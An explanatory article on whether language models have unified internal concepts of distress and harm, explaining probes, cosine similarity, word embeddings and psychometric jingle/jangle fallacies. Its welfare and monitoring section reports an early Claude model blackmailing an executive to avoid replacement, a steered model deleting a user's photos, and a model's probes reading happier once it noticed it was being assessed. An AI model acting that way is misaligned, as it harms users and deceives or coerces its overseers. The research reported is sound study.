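# Whether language models hold unified internal concepts of traits such as distress or harm

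## What it means for a language model to have one concept of distress or harm

A language model predicts how a text continues, and good predictions depend in part on how the people in the text feel. English speakers can use the word "distress" for what a woman feels when she burns her hand on a stove, what a man feels when he buries his wife, and what a boy feels when his class laughs at him for stumbling while reading aloud. A model that processes passages about these events may have one internal concept of distress that applies to all three, or it may have three concepts that people describe with one word. The same question applies to harm, which covers a stabbing, a pension fraud and a poisoned well.

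Whether a language model has one concept of distress is partly an empirical question, because researchers can examine the model's internal representations. The answer also depends on how much "one concept" is taken to mean. In the full sense, a model has a unified concept of distress if a single internal representation covers the different kinds of distress, differs from related concepts such as fear or anger, and functions as a unit when the model responds. Much of the available evidence bears on only part of this definition.

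### Activations, directions and two ways of measuring them

A model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position in the text using the positions before it, so the numbers for "cold" differ between "the drink was cold" and "the reply was cold". The model uses the last layer's list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. Even in a small model, each activation contains a couple of thousand numbers.

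A language model builds up emotional meaning across its layers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, and the two messages differ only in the first digit of the dose. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear difference in emotional content. In later layers, a measure of terror rose for the dangerous dose, although the user had expressed only relief. Early layers mostly represent what the words suggest by themselves, so researchers looking for a concept of distress that goes beyond vocabulary have to examine later ones.

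An activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a line in that space along which some property increases or decreases. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and that they average (1, 1) on neutral texts, (5, 1) on texts about burns and (4, 5) on texts about bereavement. Subtracting the neutral average gives a direction of (4, 0) for burns and (3, 4) for bereavement.

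Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of the matching numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. Here it is (4×3 + 0×4) / (4×5), or 0.6, so burns and bereavement seem to have a lot in common.

If we replace the neutral texts with texts about angry people, which average (4, 1), the arrows become (1, 0) and (0, 4), and their cosine is 0. The cosine changes even though the model doesn't, because the anger texts also have what the burn and bereavement texts appeared to share. Texts that lack the trait but otherwise resemble those that have it are called control texts, and the choice of them matters a great deal in practice. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) compared directions for pain and for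 fear across about two dozen models. The average cosine was 0.12 when the controls for pain included frightening sentences, and 0.58 when both directions used neutral controls.

In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, although it would be unremarkable in two dimensions.

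A direction also gives each text a score, which is how far the text's activation lies along it. The AUC is calculated by pairing every distressing text with every control text and taking the share of pairs in which the distressing text scores higher. If three distressing texts score 5, 4 and 2, and three controls score 3, 1 and 0, the distressing text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (all but 2 against 3), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC also depends on the choice of controls. The same direction could reach 1 against railway timetables and 0.5 against accounts of angry people.

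### Four claims of rising strength

With these tools, "the model has one concept of distress" breaks up into four claims:

1. The words for the trait occur in similar company.
2. One read-out detects every kind of the trait.
3. The kinds share a component that their near neighbours lack.
4. The model uses that component when it responds.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Claim 1 is about vocabulary, and requires only that words like "agony", "grief" and "humiliation" appear in text near words like "unbearable" and "suffered". Claim 2 is about situations, which a passage can describe without any of these words. For example, "They laughed, and he sat down without finishing the line" describes a humiliation. A read-out that works on passages about burns and funerals could miss this one completely, even if claim 1 is true.

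Claim 2 is still modest, because detection is easy. A read-out for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) would pick out all three opening passages, but also a parking fine. Even methods with no access to a model's internal activity do fairly well at this. Tagliabue and colleagues separated pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 using four static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it.

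Claim 2 can also hold without claim 3 if a single read-out combines unrelated notions. Suppose the directions for burns, bereavement and humiliation each have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. Their sum has a cosine of 1/√3, about 0.58, with each of the three, so texts about any of them score high along it, even though the three directions have nothing in common. Building the read-out from burns and bereavement alone and then testing it on humiliation would reveal this, because the sum of the first two directions is perpendicular to the third.

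As for claim 4, a model's activations can contain information that doesn't affect a particular response. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered three open-weight models (models anyone can download and inspect) by adding a pain direction to their activations while they ran. He then asked the models what, if anything, had changed. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could distinguish pain from sadness at the point where the answer began, with a balanced accuracy of 98% to 100%, but the models almost never mentioned pain. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, did not name it in any of 2,880 steered trials.

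The same direction did change what that model chose. When Qwen2.5-32B was offered one button that deleted the user's photographs and another that turned on a desk lamp, it chose the deletion at least 80% of the time when steered towards pain, and no more than 29% of the time when steered towards sadness. So "uses" in claim 4 needs to refer to a specific kind of response. A component may affect a choice between buttons without affecting the answer to a question about inner states, so a study that tests only one of these doesn't show whether the component affects the other.

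### Three possible arrangements

If each kind of a trait has its own direction, the angles between these directions can follow three broad patterns. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) calls them collapse, isolation and integration. In collapse, all the kinds lie along one direction and their cosines are near 1. The directions then indicate that something distressing has happened, but don't distinguish a burn from a funeral. In isolation, the directions are unrelated and their cosines are near 0. In integration, the directions are distinct but share a component, and their cosines fall in between.

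The cosine between two directions gives the size of their shared component if each direction is the sum of a common part and a part of its own, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. For directions of length 1, the cosine is the dot product. Every term in that product is zero except the common part times itself, so the cosine equals the squared length of the common part.

Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, one for each moral concern in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological framework that treats care and harm as a single concern. The mean cosine between the probes' directions was 0.26. Under the assumption above, about a quarter of each direction (in squared length) is common to all six, and the rest is specific to one concern. Six directions built the same way for concepts unrelated to morality had a mean cosine of 0.013, so the method itself is unlikely to have produced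 the overlap.

This is a clear case of integration, but it does not establish claim 3. Reblitz-Richardson built his directions against neutral sentences, and he notes that the common part might be emotional charge in general rather than anything specifically moral. Ruling that out requires controls that are emotional but not moral. Collapse has the same problem. If burns, funerals and humiliations all shared one direction, but that direction represented only unpleasantness, the cosines would be close to 1 even though the model had no concept of distress. Of the three patterns, only isolation is conclusive by itself, because kinds with unrelated directions have no shared component.

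### Representing distress and being in distress

All four claims could be true of a model that is never in distress. A novelist can understand a character's despair well enough to write about it without feeling it, and Sofroniew and colleagues similarly suggest that the model writes the part of its Assistant somewhat as an author writes a character. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that when a model represents fear, the fear may belong to someone in a story, to the user or to a persona. The paper also concedes to sceptics that human writing already contains a rich geometry of emotion concepts, so a model trained to compress that writing may inherit the relations among fear, anger and shame without having an emotional life of its own.

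Tagliabue and colleagues distinguish a state that functions as pain does from a mere representation of pain, citing Goldstein and Levinstein's preprint *AI emotions: Open questions and next steps* (2026). Paul de Font-Reaulx's *What does it mean to have a mind?* distinguishes three kinds of mental state. A system has an "as-if" mental state if it helps to interpret the system that way, a functional one if it has identifiable states whose information helps explain its behaviour, and a conscious one if being in that functional state feels like something. Evidence for claim 4 can support the functional reading but not the conscious one. Sofroniew and colleagues, who write of "functional emotions" in Claude, say the term does not imply subjective experience.

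Even on the functional reading, a state may need to do more than affect output to count as distress. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), emotions in animals and people interpret a situation and then reorganise processing across several systems in response, and the Anthropic study covers only a fragment of this. Will, Mitch and colleagues report a related worry from De Font-Reaulx in the Digital Minds Newsletter, that talk of functional emotions may be premature in what it assumes about how functionally unified the states are. A state that changed a model's processing in the same way whether a burn or a humiliation had triggered it would therefore be a better candidate for functional distress than a set of separate detectors, each with its own small effect.

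It also matters whose distress is represented. Tagliabue and colleagues write that one can represent another person's pain but have only one's own, so they look for a representation of pain as something happening now and "to me". This is hard to find because "me" is ambiguous inside a model that writes every part in a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted separate directions from Claude for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion, and for the same emotion the two were nearly perpendicular. The directions hardly changed when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the Assistant. They distinguish the current speaker from the other one, without treating the Assistant as a special case.

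A model could therefore have a unified concept across kinds of distress and still keep separate representations for different sufferers. A representation that responded only to the model's own pain might still be just a concept, like a word that a person uses only for her own headaches. Tagliabue and colleagues leave that possibility open for their own results.

### Why unity matters for welfare and for monitoring

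Most people think the capacity for pain is enough to earn a human or an animal some moral protection, so signs of distress in a model attract attention. Anthropic publishes welfare assessments of its models that draw partly on emotion probes. Will and colleagues describe a criticism by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who noticed that in one assessment the probes showed a markedly happier model once it recognised that the welfare team was asking. A calm reading is reassuring only about the kinds of distress that the probe covers. A probe built from stories of grief could miss a different kind of distress if the model represents the two separately. If the kinds share nothing beyond unpleasantness, a high reading may only mean that the topic is grim. Asking the model is a poor substitute, because Ferrara's models rarely reported a state that a probe could read almost perfectly.

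The same geometry determines how far a monitor for harm can be trusted. Nobody can collect examples of every harmful thing a model might help with. If different kinds of harm share a component, a monitor built on violence and fraud might catch a kind its builders never thought of, but if their directions are isolated, each new kind needs its own detector. If related but harmless topics also have the shared component, the monitor would raise false alarms, for example on a news report about a flood or a nurse's question about overdoses.

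Representations of distress can be worth monitoring in themselves. In one test, an AI assistant learns that the executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him 22% of the time. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering the model towards "desperate" made blackmail more frequent, while steering it towards "calm" made blackmail less frequent. The "desperate" direction was also active when a user described an eviction notice, and late in a coding session, when the model had used much of its token budget.

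## What word co-occurrence shows about whether terms share a meaning

The weakest claim about unity is that the words for a trait appear in similar contexts. Researchers can test this without looking inside a language model, by counting which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Psychologists use related methods to test whether two scales with different names measure the same trait, which is much like asking whether "distress" and "suffering" name the same thing.

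Linguists call the link between a word's meaning and its surroundings the distributional hypothesis. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, meaning the other words it occurs with and their positions. He observed that words which differ more in meaning often differ more in distribution. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same environments, except in sentences that contain both, such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". "Lawyer" shares only some of these environments, because lawyers don't examine eyes.

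Many textbooks sum up the distributional hypothesis with a line from the British linguist J. R. Firth, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". In *What company do words keep*, Brunila and LaViolette compare Firth's writings with those of Zellig Harris and find two rather different theories. Harris's theory covers only language, while Firth's also includes the wider setting in which people speak. Methods that count words follow Harris, since a corpus contains the sentence "she burned her hand" but not the setting in which someone said it.

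### From counts to vectors

The simplest method is to count how often words occur near each other, using a table with one row for each word and one column for each possible neighbour. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count a word as a neighbour if it is within four words on either side. In Wikipedia, "information" occurs 3,982 times near "data", 3,325 times near "computer" and 5 times near "pie". The counts for "digital" are 1,683, 1,670 and 5, and those for "cherry" are 8, 2 and 442. Each row is a vector, so cosine similarity applies to it as it does to activations. On these three columns, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

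Raw counts give too much weight to words like "the" and "of", which occur near everything. A common correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The course notes *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) define it as:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of word pairs that contain both words, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each of them. Suppose a corpus yields 1,000,000 pairs of neighbouring words. "Distress" appears in 1,000 of these pairs, "relief" in 2,000, and both together in 20. By chance, we would expect 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 2 pairs to contain both. The actual number is ten times that, so the PMI is log₂(10), or about 3.3. A PMI of 0 would mean that the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and each additional point doubles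 the ratio of the actual number to the expected number.

"Distress" and "relief" are near opposites, but their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high because people so often write about relieving distress. PMI identifies words that occur together, which don't necessarily occur in similar contexts. "Agony" and "anguish" might seldom share a sentence, since a writer who has used one has little need for the other, but both occur near "unbearable". Finding pairs like this requires comparing whole rows of the PMI table instead of looking up a single cell.

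These rows are unwieldy because a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives each one 50,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Comparing rows also treats the columns as unrelated, so a word that occurs near "car" and a word that occurs near "automobile" are not counted as having similar neighbours. Two widely used methods, word2vec and GloVe, compress the information into a few hundred numbers per word.

The version of word2vec that Jurafsky and Martin explain gives every word two random vectors, one for its role as a target and one for its role as a neighbour. It then goes through the corpus and adjusts them. When it reaches "apricot jam", it takes "apricot" and "jam" as a real pair and draws a few random words, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix", to make false ones. For each pair it computes the dot product of the target vector w and the neighbour vector c, and turns this into an estimated probability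 that the pair is real:

P(real) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c·w))

A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a dot product of 2 gives about 0.88. The algorithm slightly adjusts the vectors so that the probability rises for the real pair and falls for the false ones. After many millions of these steps, the target vectors for "agony" and "anguish" have both moved towards the neighbour vectors of "unbearable" and "suffered". They end up close to each other even if the two words never occurred together.

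GloVe (Global Vectors) fits word vectors to ratios of co-occurrence probabilities computed from the whole corpus. As Jurafsky and Martin note, Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec also fits a table of co-occurrence counts, though implicitly, with the counts weighted by a variant of pointwise mutual information (PMI). Both methods produce static word embeddings.

### Why close vectors can stand for different concepts

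Some invented counts show how similarity of company can come apart from sameness of concept:

| Word | Near "felt" | Near "pain" | Near "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| anguish | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| relief | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| distress | 40 | 30 | 120 |

The cosine similarity between "anguish" and "relief" is 0.96, although relief is the end of anguish. Both are feelings related to pain. Opposites usually belong to the same subject and fit into the same sentences, so a method based only on surrounding words tends to put them close together.

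The cosine between "distress" and "anguish" is only 0.38 because this corpus contains a lot of shipping news, and ships send distress signals. If we delete the shipping news, their rows become identical and the cosine rises to 1. A static embedding combines all the senses of a word in a single vector, in proportions that depend on the corpus. Harris had already warned against assuming that each word has a single or central meaning. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, considers this merging of senses the core limitation of static embeddings, though he adds that further modelling can sometimes recover the separate senses from the combined vector.

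Words can also be close because they share a topic. Coffee and cups, or a surgeon and a scalpel, are part of the same events but are not alike. How much topic matters depends on the size of the window. In an experiment by Levy and Goldberg that Jurafsky and Martin describe, a window of two words on each side made the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" the names of other fictional schools. With a window of five words, the nearest neighbours were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood". Similarly, a narrow window should bring "grief" closer to "sorrow", and a wide one should bring it closer to "funeral". The corpus does not determine which window size gives the right measure of shared meaning.

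Static embeddings describe single words, but traits like distress appear in whole passages. The easiest way to get a vector for a sentence is to average its word vectors, but this ignores word order, so "The nurse hurt the patient" and "The patient hurt the nurse" get the same vector. Adding "not" to "she was in pain" shifts the average slightly, about as much as any other short word would.

Sentence-embedding models, small language models trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, take word order into account but still have trouble with opposites. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) repeats an example from Hommel and Arslan in which a popular model gave "I am the life of the party" a cosine similarity of 0.35 with "I keep in the background" and 0.32 with "I make friends easily". In *COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026), an example remark had a cosine similarity of 0.68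 with a statement about a patient's relationship with a therapist and 0.71 with the reversal of that statement. An entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, scored the statement at 0.09 and its reversal at −0.99.

All the vectors in an embedding may also share a strong common direction, which inflates every similarity. For example, the unrelated vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding a third coordinate of 2 to both gives (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Real embeddings behave similarly. In Yanitski and Westbury's analysis of a personality questionnaire, items about different traits had a similarity of about 0.57.

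In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) average the embeddings of all the items in a questionnaire and subtract the result from each one, so that similarities can fall below zero. On a 57-item questionnaire about human values, the corrected embeddings accounted for 55% of the variance in how similar the value dimensions were in human data. But the correction makes every similarity relative to the rest of the set. With only two items, subtracting their average always leaves vectors that point in opposite directions, even if the items are almost synonymous. The corrected cosine between "pain" and "grief" therefore depends on what else is in the set, much as the cosine between two directions in a model depends on the control texts.

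### Placing words on a line between two poles

A single closeness score also doesn't show in what respect two words are alike. Dolphins and alligators are about the same size but differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) draw a line through the embedding from "small" to "big", or from "safe" to "dangerous", and see where other words fall along it. A word's position is the dot product of its vector with a unit vector along the line. These positions matched people's judgements for a range of objects and properties. According to Yanitski and Westbury, the match held for many of the features but not all, and its closeness varied widely between combinations of category and feature.

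With this method, a researcher could place "bereavement" and "sunburn" on a scale from "mild" to "severe". But every word has a position on every such scale, including words to which the property doesn't apply. Two kinds of distress can have positions on the same scale even if they have nothing else in common. The method measures how much of a property a word suggests, on the assumption that the property is a single dimension.

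Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, applied the idea to emotions. He first used people's ratings of 13,915 English words to find directions in a GloVe embedding for valence, arousal (how activated a state is) and dominance (how much control it involves). The directions predicted the ratings with correlations of 0.73, 0.58 and 0.67. He then estimated a direction for each of 27 emotions from the words in 58,009 Reddit comments that annotators had labelled with those emotions.

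Before comparing the 27 directions, Plisiecki removed each one's component along their average, which he calls "generic emotionality". What remained matched psychological theory fairly well. Joy and love were at the pleasant end of valence, and fear, anger and embarrassment were at the unpleasant end. Fear and anger had higher arousal than sadness. Dominance added almost nothing beyond valence, since the two correlated at 0.96. Once he controlled for valence, anger and disgust were higher in dominance than fear.

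The average direction draws on joy and gratitude as much as on grief, so whatever it represents is broader than distress. Much of what the unpleasant emotions share beyond it may be negative valence. A component specific to distress would have to remain after removing both the average direction and valence, and the study did not look for one. The directions for individual emotions were also weak predictors of annotators' labels, with correlations of 0.16 for grief, 0.30 for fear and 0.36 for sadness.

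### Scales that share a name, and scales that should

For more than a century, psychologists have faced the problem that one word can name several traits and several words can name the same trait. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they capture different things because their names differ. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give "grit" and "conscientiousness" as an example of the jangle fallacy, since the statement "I finish whatever I begin" could belong to a measure of either. They cite an analysis of the American Psychological Association's database of tests that found more than 38,000 constructs, the traits that tests are meant to measure.

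If a language model represented pain, suffering, fear and distress as one thing, treating them as four traits would be a jangle. If its representations of a burn and a humiliation were unrelated, treating both as "distress" would be a jingle. *Beyond redundancy*, an article on the growing number of constructs in psychology, argues that researchers have worried mostly about jangles, partly because standard statistical tools make redundant scales easy to detect. Jingles have received less attention, although a shared term can hide important differences.

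Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, searched for both mistakes automatically. They used the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of 4,452 questionnaire items that make up 459 scales with 277 distinct labels. They embedded each item, averaged the item vectors to get a vector for each scale, and embedded the labels separately. A jingle should then appear as a pair of scales with similar labels but dissimilar content, and a jangle as a pair with dissimilar labels but similar content.

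The study used a sentence-embedding model rather than static embeddings, and trained it further on 200,000 pairs of items to predict how strongly people's answers to the two items correlate. The vectors therefore contain some information about behaviour that counting neighbouring words could not provide. The model's predictions correlated with the observed relations at 0.96 for items it had seen in training, 0.64 for new items, and 0.63 for whole scales made of new items. The wording of two new items thus accounted for about 40% of the variation in how closely people's answers to them were related.

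That figure ignores the direction of the relation. Wulff and Mata compared their predictions with absolute correlations, so two items that everybody answers in opposite ways count as closely related. This is reasonable for finding items about the same dimension, but less helpful for deciding whether two scales measure the same thing. The constructs that came up most often among the candidate jangles were neuroticism and emotional stability, which psychologists generally regard as opposite ends of one dimension.

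Wulff and Mata set similarity limits for calling two scales or labels "the same" or "different", based on assumptions about how many constructs the collection contains. If there were only five, all equally common, one pair of scales in five would measure the same construct, so the least similar 80% of pairs should be different. This gave an upper limit for "different" of 0.37 for scales and 0.25 for labels. If there were 100 equally common constructs, one pair in 100 would match, so the most similar 1% should be the same. This gave a lower limit for "same" of 0.64 for scales and 0.50 for labels. With these limits they found 504 candidates, of which 340 were jingles and 164 were jangles.

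Some of the candidates are convincing. Two scales called "orderliness" had a similarity of only 0.3, because one concerns tidiness ("leave a mess in my room") and the other routine. The labels "friendliness" and "amiability" are similar (0.66), but one scale covers bad moods and the other covers warming to people quickly. Many of the jangles (scales with different names but similar content) are less interesting, because the two scales have items in common. On average, they shared 3.8 items out of a possible 9.7.

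The cut-off is harder to defend as a way to count traits. The 459 scales form 105,111 pairs, and the top 1%, about 1,050 pairs, count as having the same content whatever their wording. If Wulff and Mata had assumed 20 constructs instead of 100, more than 5,000 pairs would have counted. They describe the choice as arbitrary but principled, and report that the number of fallacies changes with the criterion while the ratio of jingles to jangles stays about the same. Plisiecki calls the threshold largely arbitrary. A similarity score can rank pairs of scales from most to least alike, but researchers need some other basis for deciding how alike two scales must be to count as one.

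Wulff and Mata also regrouped the scales and gave each group a new label. Using 150 groups left 154 mismatches, while using 68 left 228, which they considered acceptable in exchange for having fewer than half as many constructs. They present such results as a starting point for debate among experts, and point out in their later article that constructs with similar meanings need not be identical. For example, feeling stressed and having raised levels of the hormone cortisol are described in similar terms, but a person can have one without the other.

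### Structure in the wording and structure in the answers

Factor analysis is psychologists' standard tool for deciding how many traits a questionnaire measures. It looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that would explain the correlations between people's answers to every pair of items. Semantic factor analysis applies the same procedure to the cosine similarities between the items' embeddings, so nobody has to answer the questionnaire.

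Yanitski and Westbury used word co-occurrence to analyze a 50-item questionnaire for the Big Five personality traits and compared the result with the answers of 874,434 people. Their criteria for choosing the number of factors supported five and six equally, and they kept five. Three of these factors each corresponded mainly to one trait, while the other two mixed most of the extraversion items with five of the agreeableness items. On a scale where 1 means identical, the match between a factor and its closest counterpart in the human data was 0.92 for openness but only 0.52 for agreeableness. Across pairs of items, similarity of meaning correlated with similarity of answers at 0.46.

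How well such predictions work depends heavily on the questionnaire. Yanitski and Westbury report that Arnulf and colleagues, using older methods based on single words, explained 47% to 79% of the variation in correlations between answers in surveys about working life. The same methods explained almost nothing on a personality inventory. Arnulf and colleagues suggested that people answer personality items by drawing on a wide range of past behaviour, which the wording does not reveal.

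The most relevant comparison for distress, also described by Yanitski and Westbury, comes from Kojima and colleagues, who analysed 145 Japanese-language items on psychiatric symptoms, once by wording and once by patterns of response. Both analyses produced a general factor that covered every item, and the two factors were almost identical, with a match of 0.97. The narrower factors differed. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed a single factor in people's answers but not in the wording, probably because they tend to occur in the same people but are described in different terms.

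A general factor of this sort could reflect one trait of distress, but it could also arise in other ways. Clark and Watson, whom Yanitski and Westbury cite, observe that answers to an item with almost any negative mood word will partly reflect neuroticism. The general factor might therefore come from the negative wording itself. Symptoms can also cause one another. In an example from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a panic attack makes a person worry about the next one, and the worry makes her avoid places. Answers about panic, worry and avoidance would then correlate even if no single state caused all three.

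### Clusters before anyone has answered

In *COMPASS 2.0*, Lin examined how much structure comes from the wording of questionnaires alone. He collected 702 texts from 35 sources. Thirty-four of the sources were psychological instruments, covering subjects such as depression, trauma, loneliness and personality. The other was the Research Domain Criteria, a framework for mental health research that defines its constructs independently of conventional diagnoses.

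He embedded the texts, found the nearest neighbour of each, and saw that they clustered by subject without any data from respondents. For the median source, 5% of the items had a nearest neighbour from another subject area with one embedding model, and none did with a second. The 49 definitions in the Research Domain Criteria were written to apply across diagnoses, yet 82% of them were closest to a definition from their own domain, compared with 18% expected by chance. In a few cases, the style of a text affected its nearest neighbour more than its subject did. One short personality test consists of pairs of adjectives, and 70% of its items were closest to texts on other subjects, mostly the one-word item names on scales that clinicians fill in.

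Clusters like this become a problem when researchers use questionnaire items to measure people. Some systems score a patient's speech by its similarity to the items. A standard depression questionnaire and a standard trauma questionnaire both ask about sleep, and the two items have a cosine similarity of 0.90, so anything a patient says about sleep will raise both scores. Across many patients, the two scores will be correlated even if the two kinds of sleep problem never occur in the same person.

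If the columns of a matrix A are the item vectors and e is the vector of something a patient says, the item scores are Aᵀe. When speech varies equally in all directions, AᵀA, the table of similarities between the items, determines the correlations between these scores. In a simulation where speech contained no information about symptoms, the resulting pattern had a correlation of 0.47 with the true pattern of symptoms, because the true pattern partly resembled the items' wording.

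Lin then tested clinical interviews with 275 people who had also filled in the two questionnaires. In the first group of 189, the pattern of item scores from speech correlated at 0.68 with the wording of the items and at 0.42 with the pattern in people's own answers. After he adjusted for wording, the correlation with people's answers fell to 0.03. In the other 86 people, it fell from 0.36 to 0.13. His preregistered test found no structure beyond the wording, but simulations showed that it would have detected a moderate amount of such structure only 15% of the time.

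Lin also randomly reassigned the questionnaire answers, pairing each interview with another person's. The agreement between the two patterns did not change at all, because a table of correlations between items contains no record of who gave which answer. Scores for individual people did depend on the right pairing. An entailment model's depression scores correlated at 0.54 with people's own questionnaire totals, but the correlation fell to between −0.15 and 0.14 after the reshuffling.

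The interviews showed mostly how distressed a person was overall, and very little about which symptoms they had. The main dimension of the entailment scores correlated with the main dimension of people's answers at 0.49 in the first group and 0.60 in the second. These results don't establish a unified trait of distress, because Lin used only items about depression and trauma. Without comparison items about anger or boredom, the common dimension could be as broad as feeling bad.

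### Words for harm that widen over time

Because an embedding reflects its corpus, researchers can also trace changes in a word's use by computing separate embeddings from texts of different periods and comparing the word's nearest neighbours in each. Plisiecki writes that static embeddings dominate this research because their neighbours are easy for a person to inspect. Psychologists call one such change "concept creep", Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of harm-related words such as "trauma", "abuse" and "bullying" to cover new and milder cases. Wulff and Mata mention it alongside jingle and jangle fallacies as a reason for clearer concepts.

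A word whose meaning is widening should appear alongside a wider range of other words. But this would happen whether "trauma" had become one broader concept or had split into two, one for injuries that surgeons treat and another for painful memories, so the wider range alone would not distinguish these cases. A vector computed from a corpus that spans several decades also mixes older and newer uses, in proportions that depend on how much text survives from each period.

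### From similar use to a shared representation

If "distress", "suffering" and "anguish" have similar vectors, writers used them in similar ways in a particular body of text. This is a good reason to suspect that their meanings overlap and to look for other kinds of evidence, but it doesn't establish that a single trait lies behind the words. According to Yanitski and Westbury, Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the test's results. Agreement between a questionnaire's wording and people's answers can support the conclusion that the questionnaire measures such an attribute, but can't establish it.

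Harris made a similar distinction in 1954, when he asked whether distributional structure is real. He thought it certainly existed in the language, in the sense that the relations hold in the data. He treated its existence in speakers as an empirical question that distributional analysis did not directly investigate. He expected speakers' habits to reflect much of the structure, but wanted outside evidence, such as word-association tests or new words that people form on the same patterns.

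The vector that a language model first assigns to a token resembles a static embedding, but later layers adapt it to the context, so two words that start out close together may have quite different activations in a particular passage. GloVe vectors come from a different algorithm and usually a different corpus, so they can't show how a given model represents that passage, but they are a useful baseline. If averaged word vectors separate painful texts from control texts nearly as well as a probe does, the probe may be detecting little more than vocabulary.

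## How a trait is read from a model's internal activity

A model's activations can contain information that word counts don't, such as who in a passage is in pain and whether the pain has stopped. Researchers read a trait from activations by recording them for texts with the trait and for control texts, finding a direction that separates the two groups, and testing it on new texts. Even if a direction separates the texts almost perfectly, the model may not use it, and other directions may also separate them.

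### From texts to a direction

Tagliabue and colleagues began their search for pain with 200 short sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure. The five control categories cover threats that have not yet caused harm, anger and disgust, bad news about the world, harmless sensations such as sunlight on the skin, and neutral statements like "The train enters the station". In one version of the dataset, every sentence follows a template and only one or two words change, so length and grammar don't reveal the category. A second version uses freer wording.

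The researcher then runs the model on each sentence. A sentence of 15 tokens produces 15 activations at every layer, so the researcher picks a layer and reduces 15 lists of numbers to one. Researchers commonly average them or take the last one, which the model computes after processing the whole sentence. Tagliabue and colleagues added "I feel:" to every sentence and read the activation at the colon, where the model is about to name a feeling. They used the same suffix for their fear and sadness directions, which behaved differently from the pain direction, which is evidence that the suffix alone didn't create the pain direction.

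The simplest direction is the difference of means:

v = (mean activation of trait texts) − (mean activation of control texts)

A new text with activation h gets the score h·v. Suppose activations have only two numbers, control texts average (0, 0), and painful texts average (2, 2). Then v is (2, 2), and a text with activation (3, 1) scores 3×2 + 1×2 = 8.

A logistic probe learns its direction from labelled examples instead, and turns the score into a probability:

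P(trait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is the direction and b is a number that shifts the threshold. Training adjusts both in small steps to raise the probability for the painful texts and lower it for the controls.

The two methods can disagree because a probe accounts for how much activations vary within each group. In the example, suppose the first number has a variance of 1 within each group and the second has a variance of 16, perhaps because it also depends on how formal the wording is. The difference of means still gives both numbers equal weight. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the best direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, which in this case divides each difference by that number's variance. The result is (2/1, 2/16), or (2, 0.125), about 41 degrees away from (2, 2). Using this direction instead of the difference of means raises the AUC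 from 0.75 to 0.93. A logistic probe with plenty of data would find nearly the same direction, but with a few hundred texts and thousands of dimensions it can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, while the difference of means requires only two averages.

Tagliabue and colleagues kept the difference of means and corrected it for this kind of irrelevant variation. They computed the principal components of the control activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the control texts vary along them. They then took the leading components u₁, …, uₖ that together account for half of the variance, and removed them from the pain direction:

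v′ = v − (u₁·v)u₁ − … − (uₖ·v)uₖ

In the two-number example, the control texts vary most along (0, 1), which accounts for 16/17 of their variance. Removing this direction changes (2, 2) to (2, 0), which has an AUC of 0.92.

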